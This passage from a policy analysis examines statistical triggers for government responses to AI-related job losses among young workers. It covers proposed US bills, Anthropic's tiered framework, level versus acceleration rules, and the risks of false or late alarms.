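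Several newer proposals contain a trigger. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden released the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which builds on the 2025 unemployment insurance bill. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The act also includes a jobseeker's allowance and "Transition Wages" for people displaced by AI who go back to school or retrain (Senate Finance Committee, 2026, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*).

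Rep. Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced in August 2026, would tax large AI companies at rates that rise with unemployment. A company would pay a percentage of the value of the tokens it processes (the small units of text in which AI companies measure use) or a percentage of its AI revenue, whichever is higher. PolicyRisk reports that the rates would be 2% and 3%, respectively, while unemployment was 5.0% or less. The bill uses the U-4 unemployment rate, which includes people who have given up looking because they think there is no work, so it is a few tenths of a point higher than the official rate. The money would pay for jobs in housing, infrastructure, and child and elder care.

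Senator Brian Schatz has proposed "an automatic, whole of government response" if national unemployment is above 5.5% for two quarters in a row, according to Stocktwits' *AI Tax Coming?*.

Anthropic's June 2026 *Economic Policy Framework* sorts policies into three tiers, with the unemployment rate as the "primary trigger." With unemployment around 5%, Anthropic (2026) recommends preparation, such as investment accounts for all Americans and insurance that tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. At around 10%, it would expand unemployment benefits and retraining. If unemployment passed historical peaks, Anthropic would consider new taxes and a universal basic income. It also suggests watching pay, labor force participation, underemployment and labor's share of national income.

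These tiers can guide planning, but they aren't a working trigger because they have no time window and no threshold values for the other signals. Even the highest tier's number is unclear, since the highest monthly unemployment rate since 1948 was just under 15%, in April 2020, while estimates for the Great Depression are around 25%.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Indicator and value | Real trigger? |
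|---|---|---|---|
| New York's automation checkbox | In force | None | No |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Bill | None | No |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Draft bill | Unemployment of 8.5% for the longest benefits | Yes |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Bill | U-4 unemployment above 5.0% | Yes |
| Schatz's proposal | Proposal | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | Yes, for starting |
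| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal | Unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and above past peaks | No |

Extended Benefits is therefore still the only one of these triggers in force, and it predates today's AI by half a century. Google has endorsed bipartisan bills on training and worker support. Anthropic says it would pay its "fair share" of new taxes and support rules that slow displacement at the second tier, provided they apply to every firm. But neither company has promised to change its own conduct when a statistic reaches a set value.

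All of these triggers use national or state unemployment, which would barely show what has happened to young workers. Out of every 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in the payroll data, at most about 120 are missing from exposed occupations, and this age group is less than a tenth of the sample. Even if all of them were unemployed, which is unlikely, the overall rate would rise by less than 1.2 points. A trigger meant to detect a decline in entry-level jobs would have to measure those jobs directly.

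### A 10% rule for young workers

Suppose Congress had passed a law in 2022 to subsidize first jobs in exposed occupations once young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 10% behind their employment in the least exposed fifth. In the payroll data, the gap between those fifths grew by 13.2 points between 2022 and 2024. That would have triggered the subsidy even if employment in the least exposed fifth had grown by 30%, because the shortfall would still have been just over 10%. In the American Community Survey, the gap grew by only 2.2 points, so a law based on that survey would not have triggered the subsidy.

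Legislators could restrict the rule to professional services, information and finance, where the two sources nearly agree. Data from either source would then have triggered the subsidy, but the program might be narrower than legislators wanted.

A trigger rule would also have to specify which version of the statistic counts. A 10% threshold applied to the Stanford economists' first within-firm estimate for the most exposed jobs, about 11%, would have started a program in August 2025, but their revised estimate of about 5% would not have met the threshold. Extended Benefits avoids this kind of dispute because the Labor Department publishes the rate that counts.

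Deciding when to stop the subsidy is harder than deciding when to start it. Young workers' headcount can take four years to recover from a one-year hiring freeze, so a subsidy that ended only when employment recovered would keep paying for hires that employers were making anyway. A better rule would start the subsidy based on employment and stop it once hiring of young workers had matched the comparison group's for, say, a year.

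### Level or acceleration

A rule can respond to the size of the shortfall or to how fast its growth is changing. If G is the shortfall in a given month, acceleration over a year is

acceleration = (G now − G six months ago) − (G six months ago − G a year ago).

The table compares two invented paths. In the steady one, the shortfall grows by 0.4 points a month. In the other, it grows by 0.1 points a month but jumps by an extra 6 points in month 25. One rule triggers policy when the shortfall reaches 10%, the other when acceleration reaches 3 points.

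| Month | Steady path: shortfall | Steady path: acceleration | Path with jump: shortfall | Path with jump: acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 24 | 9.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 36 | 14.4 | 0 | 9.6 | −6.0 |
| 42 | 16.8 | 0 | 10.2 | 0 |

On the steady path, the level rule triggers policy in month 25 and the acceleration rule never does. On the path with a jump, the acceleration rule triggers policy immediately, in month 25, while the level rule doesn't until month 40. The level rule is therefore better suited to gradual displacement, and the acceleration rule to a jump. Acceleration is no use for deciding when to end the policy, though, because it falls to zero or below within a year of a jump even if nobody has been rehired.

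Acceleration also magnifies errors in the data. The formula counts the figure from six months ago twice, and the current and year-ago figures once each. If chance moves each month's figure by about 1 point, it moves the acceleration by √(1 + 4 + 1), or about 2.4 points. Acceleration would then pass 3 points by chance in roughly one month in nine, causing a false alarm in most years. Averaging three months at a time reduces this to under 2% of months, if the errors are independent, but delays the signal. Only payroll records and similarly large sources are precise enough for a rule like this.

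The shortfall reported by Brynjolfsson and colleagues resembles the steady path. If it grew evenly to the 15% they found for July 2025, it passed 10% sometime in 2024. Its growth has not sped up since. A rule triggered by a 10% shortfall would be active today, while a rule triggered by faster growth would not. Since nobody knows which path comes next, a law could include both rules and act when the shortfall crosses either threshold, as the 2025 Senate bill does for unemployment.

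### How much proof each action needs

A person who has lost a job needs money for rent whether software, interest rates or bad management caused the loss. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for a stronger safety net on this basis, to help people who lose a job "for any reason". However, a government that wants to tax or restrict AI because it destroys jobs has to show that AI caused the losses.

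| Action | What the government needs to know | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits | Jobs are scarce | Money goes to people who are out of work for some other reason |
| Subsidy for hiring beginners | Beginners in particular cannot get hired | The government pays for hires that firms would have made anyway |
| Retraining for a new occupation | Jobs in the old one will not return | People leave work that was about to recover |
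| Higher tax on AI because of job losses | AI caused the losses, and roughly how many | AI gets dearer in a slump that it did not cause |
| Limit on deploying AI | AI is removing jobs faster than people can adjust, and the limit would save them | The country loses the productivity and saves few jobs |

By this standard, the trigger for Casar's tax is too loose, because its rates would rise with unemployment even in a recession that AI companies did nothing to cause, such as one set off by an oil shock or a banking crisis. The need for public jobs grows in any recession, which justifies spending more. But it doesn't explain why AI companies should pay a higher rate at that moment, even if the tax is mainly a way to raise money, as its sponsors could argue. The low starting rates are easier to defend. If Casar is right that companies get a tax break when they automate a job, a small tax on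 AI corrects for it at any level of unemployment.

Anthropic's second tier has the same problem. Unemployment reached 10% in 2009 and exceeded it in 2020, and AI caused neither increase. Anthropic intends its tiers for disruption caused by AI, so the rules it would support for slowing displacement need a second test, such as evidence that jobs fell most at firms that had recently moved work to AI.

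Wyden's Transition Wages would require someone to decide which laid-off workers AI had displaced, and New York's checkbox suggests that employers will not volunteer that information. If the payments went to anyone laid off from an occupation highly exposed to AI, some would go to people who lost their jobs for other reasons, but no one would have to prove what caused each layoff.

### False alarms, late alarms and manipulation

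A false alarm does less harm when it triggers benefits than when it triggers restrictions on employers. If the Sahm rule had sent out checks in July 2024, the government would have spent money while the economy was still growing, and then the checks would have stopped. A limit on AI deployment triggered by the same signal could have delayed investments for years. Legislators can therefore accept a sensitive trigger for benefits but should require a stricter one, with a longer window and a second indicator, for restrictions on employers.

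The opposite risk is that a trigger responds too late. Suppose unemployment jumps from 4% to 6% in January and stays there. The Sahm rule would be triggered by January's figure, published in early February. A three-month average would pass 5.5% in March. Schatz's rule needs two full quarters, so it could not take effect before July, when some workers laid off in January would be close to using up 26 weeks of benefits. Waiting two quarters makes sense for a large and expensive program, but a government could send smaller payments earlier.

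Employers may also manipulate a measure once money depends on it. New York's notice rule applies to layoffs of at least 25 people or a third of the staff at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*. A company can avoid the rule by dismissing fewer people at a time. If reporting an AI layoff led to a tax, companies would have even more reason to call it a restructuring. An advantage of national statistics is that no single employer can move them much, but a firm could still retitle its trainees to qualify for a subsidy limited to exposed occupations. Casar's bill would tax the higher of tokens and revenue. In interview remarks reproduced by TaxProf Blog, he said this prevents companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

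Relying on data from a single company creates a different problem. ADP could lose clients, change its job codes or stop sharing its records, and a program that depended on them would then start or stop for reasons unrelated to the labor market. Anthropic says of its own index that "data from a single company cannot tell the whole story", and because an AI tax would affect the company, it also has an interest in what the index shows. Official statistics are safer but slower. One solution is a trigger with two stages. If payroll data passed the trigger value, the Labor Department would have to investigate and publish its findings within, say, 90 days, and funding would begin once official records confirmed the change. If those records took too long, modest, temporary support could start without them.

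### Acting before a threshold

Waiting for a trigger may be a mistake if the lost jobs will not come back. Suppose a subsidy for hiring beginners costs $1 billion a year and would prevent half the damage if AI crossed a threshold that year. If the jobs returned later and the damage came to $5 billion, the subsidy would be worth paying when the chance of crossing the threshold that year was above 40%. If the threshold were a tipping point, so that the jobs never returned and the damage came to $15 billion, a chance of about 13% would be enough. Nobody knows the real numbers, but permanent losses justify acting on weaker evidence.

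The argument for acting before labor-market data show disruption is strongest for measures that are cheap or useful anyway. Anthropic makes this argument for its investment accounts, which need time to grow and so have to begin before disruption shows up in the statistics. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from Equitable Growth, similarly argues that uncertainty about the pace of job loss does not excuse failing to help workers now. The case for early action is also strong for modernizing benefit systems. Many states process unemployment claims on old computers that broke down under the volume of claims during the pandemic, and a well-designed trigger achieves little if payments arrive months late.

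Limits on AI are harder to justify in advance. To prevent a tipping point, they would have to come early, when there is the least evidence that one is near. They would also delay any benefits AI brings to customers and other workers. GovAI's brief describes the dilemma as a choice between overreacting, which wastes resources, and underpreparing, which leaves workers without support.

An employment trigger can't resolve this, because employment gives no warning in some models, such as the one of competing all-AI firms. A government that wants time to act would have to base its early triggers on something that changes sooner, such as starting pay in exposed occupations or firms' spending on AI relative to their payrolls. The Revelio data on starting pay would already have triggered a rule with a 5% threshold, but the government's 2025 wage survey, at 4.9%, would not have.
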